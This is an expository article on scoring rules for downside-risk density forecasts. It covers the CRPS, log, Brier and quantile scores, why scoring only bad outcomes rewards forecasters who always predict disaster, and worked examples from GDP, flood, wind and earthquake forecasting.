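# Tail-weighted scoring rules for evaluating downside-risk forecasts

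## Density forecasts and how they are scored

A density forecast gives a full probability distribution for a numerical outcome, such as next year's growth in gross domestic product (GDP) or tomorrow's return on a portfolio. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule uses it to give the forecast a single numerical grade. Tail-weighted scoring rules emphasise the lower tail, the low and unfavourable end of the distribution, which matters most to many users of density forecasts. For example, a central bank wants to know how deep a recession could go, and a risk manager wants to know how much a portfolio could lose.

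The New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk* is a typical product of this kind. Every month the bank's economists publish an estimated distribution for average real GDP growth over the next four quarters, given how tight financial conditions are. They estimate four percentiles by quantile regression, which relates a chosen percentile (rather than the average) to the explanatory variables, and then fit a smooth distribution to them. *What Is "Outlook-at-Risk?"* (2023), a post on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports an estimated one in ten chance, as of November 2008, that growth would fall below −9.9 per cent. For November 2019, when financial conditions were benign, the corresponding threshold was −0.1 per cent.

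Estimates like these depend a good deal on the method. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) compares an older estimation method with a newer one, using data from 1893 to 2016. For a year that starts from median conditions, the older method gives a 5 per cent chance of growth below −2.6 per cent, while the newer one gives the same chance of growth below −1.4 per cent. In another scenario, the older method's threshold is −10.2 per cent and the newer one's is −4.6 per cent. The lowest growth rate in the 491 quarters of data was −7.2 per cent, which makes −10.2 look implausible. Most disagreements between forecasts can't be settled this way, so the forecasts have to be scored against what happened.

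### Describing the lower tail

Write Y for the outcome before anyone knows it and y for the value it takes. The distribution function F gives, for every point z on the outcome scale, the probability that the outcome is no higher than z:

F(z) = P(Y ≤ z)

The density f is the slope of F, and the area under f between two points is the probability that the outcome falls between them. The quantile at level α, written F⁻¹(α), is the value below which the outcome falls with probability α. Suppose a forecaster describes next year's growth, in per cent, by a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Then F(0) = 0.16, so the forecast probability that the economy shrinks is 16 per cent, and the quantile at level 0.05 is −1.29.

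In finance, a low quantile of a return is called Value-at-Risk. Practitioners often quote it as a positive loss and may call it the 95 per cent Value-at-Risk. If losses are recorded as negative outcomes, it is F⁻¹(0.05). The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report Online Annex* (2026) compared weekly returns on the basis trade, a bet on the price gap between a bond and its futures contract, with a Value-at-Risk figure and tracked how often the returns breached it. Growth-at-risk applies the same idea to the economy. *Words Matter* (2025) defines it as a specified lower quantile of future GDP growth, for example the 5th percentile, given the information available today.

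A quantile marks where the bad cases begin and leaves open how bad they get. Expected shortfall fills that gap. It is the average outcome within the worst α share of cases, or equally the average of all the quantiles below level α:

ES(α) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(a) da, with a running from 0 to α

For the normal forecast above, the expected shortfall at the 5 per cent level is −2.13, and the quantile is −1.29. Two forecasts can have the same quantile but very different shortfalls if one has a much longer tail.

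### What a good score has to do

A single outcome can't show whether a 10 per cent probability was right, so evaluation uses many forecasts and their outcomes. One quality it looks for is calibration, the agreement between the forecast probabilities and the frequencies that follow. The usual check is to compute F(y) for each case, the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome y. If the forecasts are calibrated, the share of outcomes below each quantile roughly equals the level of that quantile, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) states for GDP growth. For example, about 5 per cent of outcomes fall below the 5 per cent quantiles.

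A forecaster who issues the long-run historical distribution every year will be roughly calibrated as long as the future resembles the past, but will never warn of elevated risk. Such forecasts lack sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. Sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim as being as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

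A scoring rule S(F, y) combines both qualities in one number, here a penalty, so that lower is better. Not every penalty will do. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes in the distribution G can't expect a better score by reporting some other distribution F:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for all F and G, when Y has distribution G

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G, so that every other report does worse on average. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, explains that a proper rule encourages honest predictions and discourages hedging.

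A simple scoring rule can encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks a recession has a 30 per cent chance, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 for a recession and 0 for none. The expected penalty is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is smallest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting no chance of a recession. If the penalty is the squared difference instead, the expected penalty is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at p = 0.3, the probability the forecaster believes.

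Gneiting and Raftery found the same failure in real forecasts. They took 16,015 cases of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model, and turned the runs into a normal distribution around their average. They set its width at r times the spread of the five runs, leaving only r to choose. The runs were too close together, with the typical error of their average 1.55 times their typical spread, so a sensible r had to be above 1. The best r was 1.62 under the continuous ranked probability score and 2.41 under the log score, both proper scores described below. Under two improper scores that sound reasonable, the forecast density at the outcome and the forecast probability of landing within one millibar of it, the best r was 0.05 and 0.02, which would make an already overconfident system forecast with near-certainty.

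### The Brier, log and quantile scores

The Brier score grades the probability of a single yes-or-no event, and it is the squared gap from the recession example. For the event that the outcome is no higher than a threshold z, it is

BS = (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. With the normal forecast above, F(0) = 0.16, so the score for "growth at or below zero" is 0.71 if growth turns out at −1 and 0.03 if it turns out at 2.

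The log score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome:

LogS = −log f(y)

The same forecast has a log score of 2.74 if growth is −1 and 1.61 if growth is 2. The log score is strictly proper and has been in use since the 1950s. It depends only on the forecast's density at the actual outcome. If growth is −1, two forecasts with the same density at −1 get the same score, even if one puts most of its probability close by and the other puts it far away. A forecast with almost no density at the outcome gets a very large penalty, which can dominate the average over a sample. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) gives these reasons for grading macroeconomic forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score instead, which gives credit for near misses and is less sensitive to outliers.

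The quantile score, also known as the pinball or tick loss, grades a single quantile. If q is the forecast quantile at level α, then

QS = 2(1{y < q} − α)(q − y)

The penalty on each side of the quantile is proportional to the distance between quantile and outcome. At α = 0.05, each unit of distance adds 1.9 to the score if the outcome is below the quantile and 0.1 if it is above, a ratio of 19 to 1. With q = −1.29, growth of −3 scores 3.25, growth of −1 scores 0.03 and growth of 2 scores 0.33. A year of −1 scores lower than a year of 2 only because −1 is closer to the quantile, which is another reason not to read much into the score of a single case.

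These unequal rates make the α-quantile of the forecaster's belief G the best report. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 2(1 − α) per unit if the outcome lies below q and reduces it by 2α per unit if the outcome lies above. Under G, the expected increase and decrease balance exactly when G(q) = α.

The Brier score at one threshold and the quantile score at one level are both proper, but neither is strictly proper for a whole distribution. Any two forecasts with the same 5 per cent quantile get the same quantile score at that level, however much they differ elsewhere. The natural remedy is to integrate the Brier score over all thresholds or the quantile score over all levels.

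### The continuous ranked probability score

Both remedies lead to the same score, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS. Its threshold form adds up the Brier score over every point of the outcome scale:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, with z running from −∞ to ∞

Its quantile form averages the quantile score over every level:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ 2(1{y < F⁻¹(α)} − α)(F⁻¹(α) − y) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

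And its distance form uses two independent random draws X and X′ from the forecast distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives the same total as integrating the quantile score over all levels, because both integrals measure the same weighted area. On a graph, the forecast F is a rising curve and the outcome is a step from 0 to 1 at y. The region between them is the forecast's error. Each point in the region has a weight that depends on its height α: 2α to the left of y and 2(1 − α) to the right. To the left of y, the vertical strip at threshold z runs from height 0 to F(z), and its weighted length is F(z)². To the right, it runs from F(z) to 1, and its weighted length is (1 − F(z))². These are the Brier scores. The horizontal strip at level α runs between the forecast quantile and the outcome, and its length times the weight at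 that height is the quantile score.

In the distance form, E|X − y| is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. On its own it would be an improper score, since a forecaster could lower it by piling all the probability on the median. The term ½ E|X − X′| offsets the cost of spread by just enough to make honesty pay. This form is convenient when the forecast is a set of simulated draws, as many economic and weather forecasts are, because averages over the draws can stand in for the two expectations. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that needs no simulation. With lower scores as better, and w = (y − μ)/σ,

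CRPS = σ[w(2Φ(w) − 1) + 2φ(w) − 1/√π]

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. For the growth forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, an outcome of −1 gives a CRPS of 1.99, and an outcome of 2 gives 0.47.

These scores are in the unit of the outcome, here percentage points of growth. If the forecast is a single number, the term with X′ vanishes and the CRPS is the ordinary absolute error. A flat prediction of 2 per cent growth would have scored 3 in the year when growth was −1 per cent. The CRPS therefore puts density and point forecasts on one scale. Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, compared both kinds on the flow of the Tanaro river in north-west Italy during a flood in November 2002. Six hours ahead, their best single-number forecast had an average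 CRPS of 41.7 cubic metres per second, and their probabilistic forecast had one of 23.6.

The CRPS is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean. Matheson and Winkler introduced it in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), building it from thresholds on the outcome. They wanted to elicit people's personal probabilities for use in decisions. Gneiting and Raftery's paper, published as a technical report in 2005 and a journal article in 2007, set out the general theory of proper scores and is still the standard reference.

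The quantile form of the CRPS came from a flood-protection problem. Laio and Tamea imagined a river manager who must choose a water level to prepare for. Each extra unit of protection costs c, and each unit by which the river exceeds the chosen level causes a loss l. The cheapest choice on average is the forecast quantile at level 1 − c/l, and the manager's expense, after rescaling, is the quantile score at that level. Laio and Tamea then averaged this score over all ratios of cost to loss from 0 to 1, changed variables from quantile levels to thresholds, and integrated by parts to obtain the CRPS.

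They thought an average over all ratios gave too much weight to cases that no river manager faces, since flood losses usually far exceed the cost of precautions and realistic ratios are therefore low. They preferred to plot the expense against the ratio and look at the realistic part of the curve. Weighted versions of the CRPS instead keep the single number and shift its emphasis by putting a weight inside the quantile integral or the threshold integral.

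## Why the ordinary CRPS gives little weight to errors in the lower tail

The CRPS gives the true distribution the best average score, but in practice nobody knows that distribution. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. The choice of score therefore determines which errors matter most, and the CRPS gives little weight to errors in the lower tail.

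### The tail's share of the score

Take a forecaster who is exactly right: the outcome has a standard normal distribution, and so does the forecast. Write z_α for the quantile at level α. The expected quantile score at that level is

E QS = 2(E[(z_α − Y)1{Y < z_α}] − αz_α) = 2φ(z_α)

because the expectation in the brackets works out at αz_α + φ(z_α). The score is 0.80 at the median and 0.21 at the 5 per cent level. Averaging over all levels gives the expected CRPS, 1/√π or 0.564. The share of this total that comes from levels below α is Φ(√2 z_α), which is 1.0 per cent for levels below 0.05 and 3.5 per cent for levels below 0.10. The middle half of the levels, from 0.25 to 0.75, supplies 66 per cent. These shares are the same for every normal distribution, whatever its mean and standard deviation.

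The threshold form gives a slightly different figure because it splits the same total across points on the outcome scale. Thresholds below the 5 per cent quantile account for 3.6 per cent of the expected score.

A small share of the total doesn't yet prove that tail errors are cheap, because much of the total is unavoidable. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, splits the expected CRPS into two parts. If the true distribution function is G and the forecast is F, then

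E CRPS = ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz + ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz

The first part is the score of a perfect forecast. It is the same for every forecaster, so any difference between two forecasters' scores comes from the second part.

### The cost of a misplaced quantile

Suppose a forecaster puts the quantile at q + δ when the true one is q. The expected quantile score is at its minimum at q, and its slope increases from zero at a rate of 2f(q), where f is here the density of the true distribution. For small δ the error therefore costs about

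f(q)δ²

The penalty for misplacing a quantile is small in the tail because few outcomes fall between the true quantile and the forecast one. For a normal distribution, the penalty for an error of the same size is about a quarter as large at the 5 per cent quantile as at the median.

| Level α | Expected quantile score of a correct forecast | Cost of a small error, relative to the median | Share of expected CRPS from levels below α |
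|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05% |

The shares in the last column also apply to errors. If a forecaster shifts every quantile of a normal distribution by the same small amount, 1.0 per cent of the resulting penalty comes from levels below 0.05.

The approximation is also reasonably accurate for larger errors. If growth follows the normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, a median that is one percentage point off adds 0.195 to the expected quantile score. A 5 per cent quantile that is one point too high adds 0.067, and one that is a point too low adds 0.039. The contrast can be sharper with heavier tails. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off more slowly than the normal's, a small error at the 5 per cent quantile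 adds a tenth as much as the same error at the median.

The CRPS penalty rises with the square of the error, and forecasters often make larger errors in the tail than in the centre, which partly offsets the low weight on the tail. For a normal distribution, an error at the 5 per cent quantile has to be about twice as large as one at the median to receive the same penalty.

But a forecaster could get the growth distribution right everywhere except at the bottom, and declare that growth can't fall below −1.29 per cent. This moves the worst 5 per cent of the distribution up to that point, although the true expected shortfall is −2.13. By Machete's formula, the mistake adds 0.0011, or 0.1 per cent, to an expected CRPS of 1.128. Shifting a correct forecast by 0.09 percentage points would raise the expected score as much, but the tail error is far worse for anyone who wants to know how deep a recession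 could go.

The CRPS can also fail to separate a forecast that understates risk from one that overstates it, because the formula squares the difference between F and G. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, give a formula for the expected CRPS when both the outcome and the forecast follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. They studied large positive outcomes, but the result is the same for losses with the sign reversed. In one of their cases, reversing the sign gives a true 1 per cent quantile of −5.8. By their formula, a forecast that puts this quantile at −2.6 has the same expected CRPS, 0.68, as one that puts it at −11.2. A perfect forecast would score 0.58. Both forecasts are also wrong in the centre, so the tail isn't the only source of the penalty, but a user who saw only the two scores couldn't tell which forecast understated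 the risk.

### The log score treats tail errors differently

The CRPS gives little weight to errors in the lower tail because it adds up Brier scores, which penalise errors in probability only by their absolute size. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster states r, the expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one by (r − p)². Stating 1 per cent for a 5 per cent event therefore adds 0.0016 to the expected score, while stating 60 per cent for a 50 per cent event adds 0.01, about six times as much.

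For the log score, the expected cost of the same error is

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

and the order reverses. The understated 5 per cent event now costs 0.041 and the overstated 50 per cent event 0.020.

| True probability | Stated probability | Extra Brier score | Extra log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 5% | 9% | 0.0016 | 0.011 |
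| 5% | 11% | 0.0036 | 0.023 |
| 5% | 0% | 0.0025 | infinite |

In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) gives the expected penalty for a small error as half the squared error times a factor that depends on the score. For the Brier score the factor is 2 at every probability. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for a 50 per cent event and about 21 for a 5 per cent event. So the Brier score and the CRPS give little weight to errors in the lower tail, but not every standard score does.

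Under the Brier score, a forecaster who calls a rare event impossible gets a better expected score than one who states more than twice its true probability, as the last two rows of the table show. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes this drawback using an event with probability 0.001, comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck there. At that probability, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 0.0021.

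The true probability gets the best expected Brier score, and a forecast of zero beats only forecasts that are further from the true probability in absolute terms. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore goes too far when it concludes from similar examples that nobody should use the score to evaluate forecasting systems because it encourages forecasts of zero. However, absolute distance is often the wrong measure for rare disasters.

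The log score also penalises understating a small probability more than overstating it by the same amount. For the 5 per cent event, stating 1 per cent adds over three times as much to the expected penalty as stating 9 per cent, while the Brier score penalises both equally. Machete recommends the log score for seasonal forecasts of drought in Britain, where understating the risk could leave water companies unprepared. For extreme inflation, Machete thinks overstatement is the greater danger, because it could set off panic buying, and recommends a different score that penalises overconfident forecasts less.

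### What the log score costs in return

The main cost is the log score's sensitivity to single outcomes. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that under a normal forecast the log score grows with the square of the distance to an extreme outcome, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. (With a Laplace forecast both grow in proportion.)

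Suppose again that growth has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. One forecaster states this correctly, while another gives the right mean but a standard deviation of 2.5. The first beats the second by an average of 0.043 a year in log score and 0.016 in CRPS. A single year with growth of −8 then cancels the lead built up over 99 average years under the log score, but only 18 under the CRPS. If the −8 is genuine, it is strong evidence for the wider forecast, and a user worried about disasters may want it to count heavily. But if it is a data error or reflects a one-off event such as a pandemic lockdown, one misleading observation can decide the comparison. Serafini and colleagues note the same weakness in the likelihood-based tests that seismologists use, which a few observations can sway.

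The log score's penalty can even be infinite. The forecaster who ruled out growth below −1.29 would lose only 0.0011 on average under the CRPS, but the first year with growth below that level would make the log score infinite, and the average would stay infinite however good the later forecasts were. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. An infinite penalty may be fair for someone who calls a possible event impossible, but it is less fair when the zero probability is an accident of the method, as when none of a thousand simulated paths happened to include a deep recession.

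Simulated forecasts also have no density until someone estimates one. *A Dimension-Reduced Multivariate Spatial Model for Extreme Events* (2025) uses the standard method, kernel density estimation, which replaces each draw with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The user has to choose the width of the bumps, and the log score can depend heavily on that choice when the outcome is in the tail. Suppose a forecast consists of 1,000 draws and the outcome is one unit below the lowest draw. If the bumps are normal and we count only the nearest draw, the log score is 18.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The CRPS can be computed from the draws without choosing a width.

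Still, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score, partly because its rankings of forecasts don't change under a smooth transformation of the outcome. Rankings by the CRPS can change, since stretching one part of the scale gives that part more weight. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), a study of macroeconomic forecasts, reports both scores. The censored likelihood score is a version of the log score for a chosen region, such as the lower tail.

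Although the CRPS gives the tail of each forecast little weight, it gives turbulent periods more weight than calm ones. Bolin and Wallin show that errors of the same relative size add ten times as much to the average CRPS when the standard deviation is ten times as large. This weighting may suit a risk manager, but it can make the score worse at detecting a wrong model. When Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations with changing volatility, the CRPS picked out the correct model considerably less often than the log score did.

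### When the low weight is a fault

There is a good argument for the way the CRPS treats the tail. The score averages the expenses of users like Laio and Tamea's river manager, with ratios of cost to loss spread evenly from 0 to 1. When losses are negative outcomes, a user with a ratio of 0.05 relies on the 5 per cent quantile.

A public forecaster may well want such an average. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a score based on the CRPS as a headline measure, and its *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* describes this score as measuring the overall value of the forecasts to a wide range of users. Few of these users need to know about the worst 5 per cent of cases, and a score that concentrated on those cases would not reflect the value of the forecasts to everyone else. On this view, the low weight on the tail is right because errors at rarely crossed thresholds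 do little harm to users as a whole.

The defence assumes that users' ratios are spread evenly and that each unit of unprotected loss hurts every user equally. ECMWF itself notes, much as Laio and Tamea did for floods, that ratios may cluster at the low end for high-impact events. The second assumption fails if protection costs every user the same. A user with a ratio of 0.05 then loses 20 times that cost for each unprotected unit, so in money terms an error at the 5 per cent level deserves 20 times the weight that the CRPS gives it.

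The ranking of two forecasters can depend on which users are included in the average. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates this with two invented forecasters who predict the time until an event. OptimisticOmar's forecasts are better for users with decision thresholds up to about six months, and PessimisticPenny's are better for those with thresholds beyond seven months. Omar does better on average over thresholds up to six months, but Penny does better when the average covers thresholds up to twelve months.

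Spreading weight evenly across decision thresholds is hard to defend in earthquake forecasting. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) defines the decision threshold as the cost of a precaution, such as an evacuation, divided by its benefit per earthquake, such as the value of the lives saved. It finds a score that emphasises small thresholds more relevant than the quadratic score. Similarly, a bank that must survive its worst days needs a score with more weight on the low quantiles. Scoring only the bad days doesn't work, because it rewards forecasters who always predict disaster.

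## Why scoring only the bad outcomes misleads

A central bank that cares mainly about recessions will miss false alarms if it compares two forecasters' average scores without the years in which the economy grew, because those are the years in which false alarms occur. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) gives an invented example in which a group shows that its model dated each of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency invests heavily in the forecasts and prepares for the next flood the model predicts, which never comes. The model had predicted "10 of the last 3 large-scale floods", and the group had never reported its false alarms.

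*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to predict catastrophe every time, and even the most skilful forecaster will look bad. The consequences can be serious. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court in 2012 sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for involuntary manslaughter. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

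A less extreme version of this approach keeps every year but multiplies its score by a weight w(y) that is larger for worse outcomes. Dropping the good years is the special case where w(y) is 1 for a recession and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of recessions instead of the number of years rescales both forecasters' average scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking.

### Why a weight on the outcome breaks a proper score

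Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that no such weight works unless it is constant. The proof takes a few lines. Let g be the density the forecaster believes in, S a proper score and w(y) a weight that is never negative. The expected weighted score of a report F is

E[w(Y)S(F, Y)] = ∫ w(y) S(F, y) g(y) dy = c ∫ S(F, y) h(y) dy

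with c = ∫ w(y)g(y) dy and h(y) = w(y)g(y)/c

The function h is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is a density. The last integral is therefore the expected ordinary score of F for an outcome with density h. Because S is proper, no report has a better expected score than h, and the constant c doesn't depend on the report. A forecaster who believes g therefore does best by reporting h, which is proportional to w times g. If S is strictly proper, every other report does worse on average. The honest report g is then worse than h unless w is constant over all the outcomes the forecaster considers possible, in which case h equals g.

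The forecaster from the earlier sections believes that growth is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so a recession has a 16 per cent chance. If only recession years are scored, the best report is the part of this distribution below zero, scaled up to a total probability of 1. The forecaster should therefore announce every year that a recession is certain, with average growth of −1.05 per cent.

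Smoother weights reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Suppose the weight doubles each time growth is one percentage point lower. Multiplying the normal density by this weight shifts it down by 2.77 points without changing its width, so the best report has a mean of −0.77 and a 65 per cent chance of recession.

Fitting a model by minimising a weighted score will produce the distorted forecast even if the forecaster is honest. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, using two-day wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They fitted one statistical model by minimising the ordinary CRPS and another by minimising the CRPS times a weight on the observed wind. The weight was 1 above the 90th percentile and fell exponentially below it. On new cases in which the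 wind exceeded the 90th percentile, the second model's CRPS was 26.3 per cent better than the first's. Over all new cases, its Brier score for predicting whether the wind would exceed that level was 18 per cent worse, because it forecast strong winds far too often.

### The weighted likelihood ratio test

Economists had already used outcome-dependent weights in a formal test. In *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, Amisano and Giacomini (2007) compared two density forecasts by multiplying each difference in their log scores by a weight that depends on the outcome, then averaging the results. The user chooses the weight to focus on the centre or on a tail. The test suits a wide range of forecasting methods, but the theorem applies directly to it even though the log score is strictly proper.

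For the lower tail, a natural weight is one minus the normal distribution function, which falls smoothly from 1 for very bad outcomes to 0 for very good ones. If the weight uses the same mean and standard deviation as the true distribution, the best report has density 2g(y)(1 − G(y)), which is the density of the worse of two independent draws from that distribution. In the growth example, the forecaster should raise the reported chance of a recession from 16 to 29 per cent. A true probability of 5 per cent should be reported as 9.75 per cent. A risk manager who picked models by this test would therefore favour those that nearly double the probability of the worst days.

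A weight on the centre distorts the score in the opposite direction, favouring forecasts that are too narrow. If the outcome is standard normal and the weight is the standard normal density, their product is proportional to exp(−y²), and so to a normal density with variance one half. A forecaster who reports half the true variance therefore scores better on average than one who reports the true distribution, which is why Gneiting and Ranjan object that forecasters can hedge the test. A larger sample does not help, because the wrong forecast has the better expected score and more data make it more likely to win.

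### The perfect forecaster and the extremist

Lerch and colleagues built the simulation that most later work cites. Each outcome is the sum of μ, which a good forecaster can foresee, and a part that nobody can. The first has variance 1/3 and the second 2/3, so the outcome is standard normal. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports a normal distribution around it with variance 2/3. The unconditional forecaster reports the standard normal every time. The extremist also knows μ but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives average scores over all 10,000 simulated cases and over only those with outcomes above 1.64, the top 5 per cent.

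| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but comes first under both scores on the extreme outcomes. Reversing every sign gives a lower-tail example: a forecaster who sets every forecast 2.5 too low beats the perfect forecaster on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

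The perfect forecaster loses because extreme outcomes usually result partly from unforeseeable bad luck. Outcomes above 1.64 average 2.06, and only a third of that average comes from μ. The perfect forecasts for these cases are therefore centred on average at 0.69, 1.37 too low, while the extremist's are centred at 3.19, only 1.13 too high. The extremist's bias makes its forecasts much worse in the other 95 per cent of cases, but the restricted score leaves those cases out.

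The threshold-weighted CRPS scores every case because it weights points on the outcome scale rather than the outcome that occurred. With weight only on points above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

The reversal depends on how much of the outcome a forecaster can foresee. If μ accounted for nearly all the variation, the perfect forecast would be close to the outcome even in extreme cases, and the extremist would overshoot by almost 2.5. Lerch and colleagues varied the share and found that the extremist wins only when predictability is weak enough. The turning point can be calculated exactly for the squared error of the central forecasts. The extremist wins on the top 5 per cent of outcomes when the foreseeable part makes up less than 39 per cent of the variance. GDP growth a year ahead, stock returns and earthquakes are hard to predict, so scoring only the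 bad outcomes is especially risky in these fields, where people are most tempted to do it.

### The same reversal in US growth forecasts

Lerch and colleagues also looked at real forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth from 1985 to mid-2011. Two of their four models predict growth from its own past, and the other two add inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. One model of each pair has fixed coefficients and volatility, and the other lets both change over time. The restricted score uses only quarters with growth below 0.1 per cent, about a tenth of them. The lower-tail score is a threshold-weighted CRPS that puts weight only on growth values up to 0.1 per cent, averaged over every quarter.

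| Model | Horizon | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, bad quarters only | Lower-tail score, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only, fixed | 1 quarter | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| Growth only, changing | 1 quarter | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| Four variables, fixed | 1 quarter | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 |
| Four variables, changing | 1 quarter | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 |
| Growth only, fixed | 4 quarters | 0.359 | 0.870 | 0.068 |
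| Growth only, changing | 4 quarters | 0.329 | 0.970 | 0.062 |
| Four variables, fixed | 4 quarters | 0.402 | 0.924 | 0.062 |
| Four variables, changing | 4 quarters | 0.420 | 0.978 | 0.080 |

The growth-only model with changing volatility scores best at both horizons over all quarters, but the simpler fixed model scores better in the bad quarters. The fixed models generally give wider forecast ranges, which improve the score when the outcome is far from the centre and worsen it in ordinary quarters. A score restricted to bad quarters leaves out the worse results in ordinary ones.

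The reversal one quarter ahead is tiny, 0.654 against 0.659 on about eleven quarters, and is weak evidence by itself. Four quarters ahead, the gap is 0.100 and the best model overall falls to third place. Under the log score, it falls from first to last. The proper lower-tail score largely restores the original ranking, and the model with changing volatility clearly leads at one quarter and is level with one of the larger models at four.

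In the same study, when inflation forecasts were scored only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models had a better CRPS four quarters ahead than for the current quarter. Forecasters should know more about the current quarter than about one a year away, so this result suggests a problem with the evaluation.

### Which cases an evaluator may select

The theorem rules out weights that depend on the outcome. It doesn't rule out weights that depend on what the forecaster knew beforehand. Let x stand for that information. Once x is known, a weight w(x) is just a fixed number, so

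E[w(x)S(F, Y) | x] = w(x) E[S(F, Y) | x]

and the honest report still gets the best expected score. A central bank can therefore grade growth forecasts only for the years that began with tight financial conditions, and a risk manager can grade only the days that followed a jump in volatility. Some of the selected years will turn out well, and these show whether the forecaster exaggerated the danger.

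In the United States, a committee sets the official recession dates months after the fact, once it has seen the data. Scoring only the forecasts for quarters that the committee later placed in a recession therefore selects forecasts by outcome.

Sorting cases by the forecast itself is also safe, as Lerch and colleagues explain, and is a good way to check calibration. An evaluator can collect all the years in which a forecaster gave a recession at least a 30 per cent chance, and compare the average stated probability with the share of those years that had a recession. The method needs more care when used to rank forecasters, because a forecaster who knows that only alarming forecasts count could avoid a bad grade by never issuing one. It is cleaner to select cases by something neither forecaster controls, and to grade both on the same cases.

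Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to make the existing evaluation methods for single-number forecasts emphasise extremes. A density forecast gives the evaluator more information, because it assigns a probability to the bad event whether or not the event occurs.

### Recent comparisons of weather models

The forecaster's dilemma has come up again in the debate over whether AI weather models can predict extremes. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) criticise two comparisons for measuring errors only where an extreme had occurred. The first is *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024). The second is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which found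 that ECMWF's physics-based model beat three leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Over all cases, most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based model.

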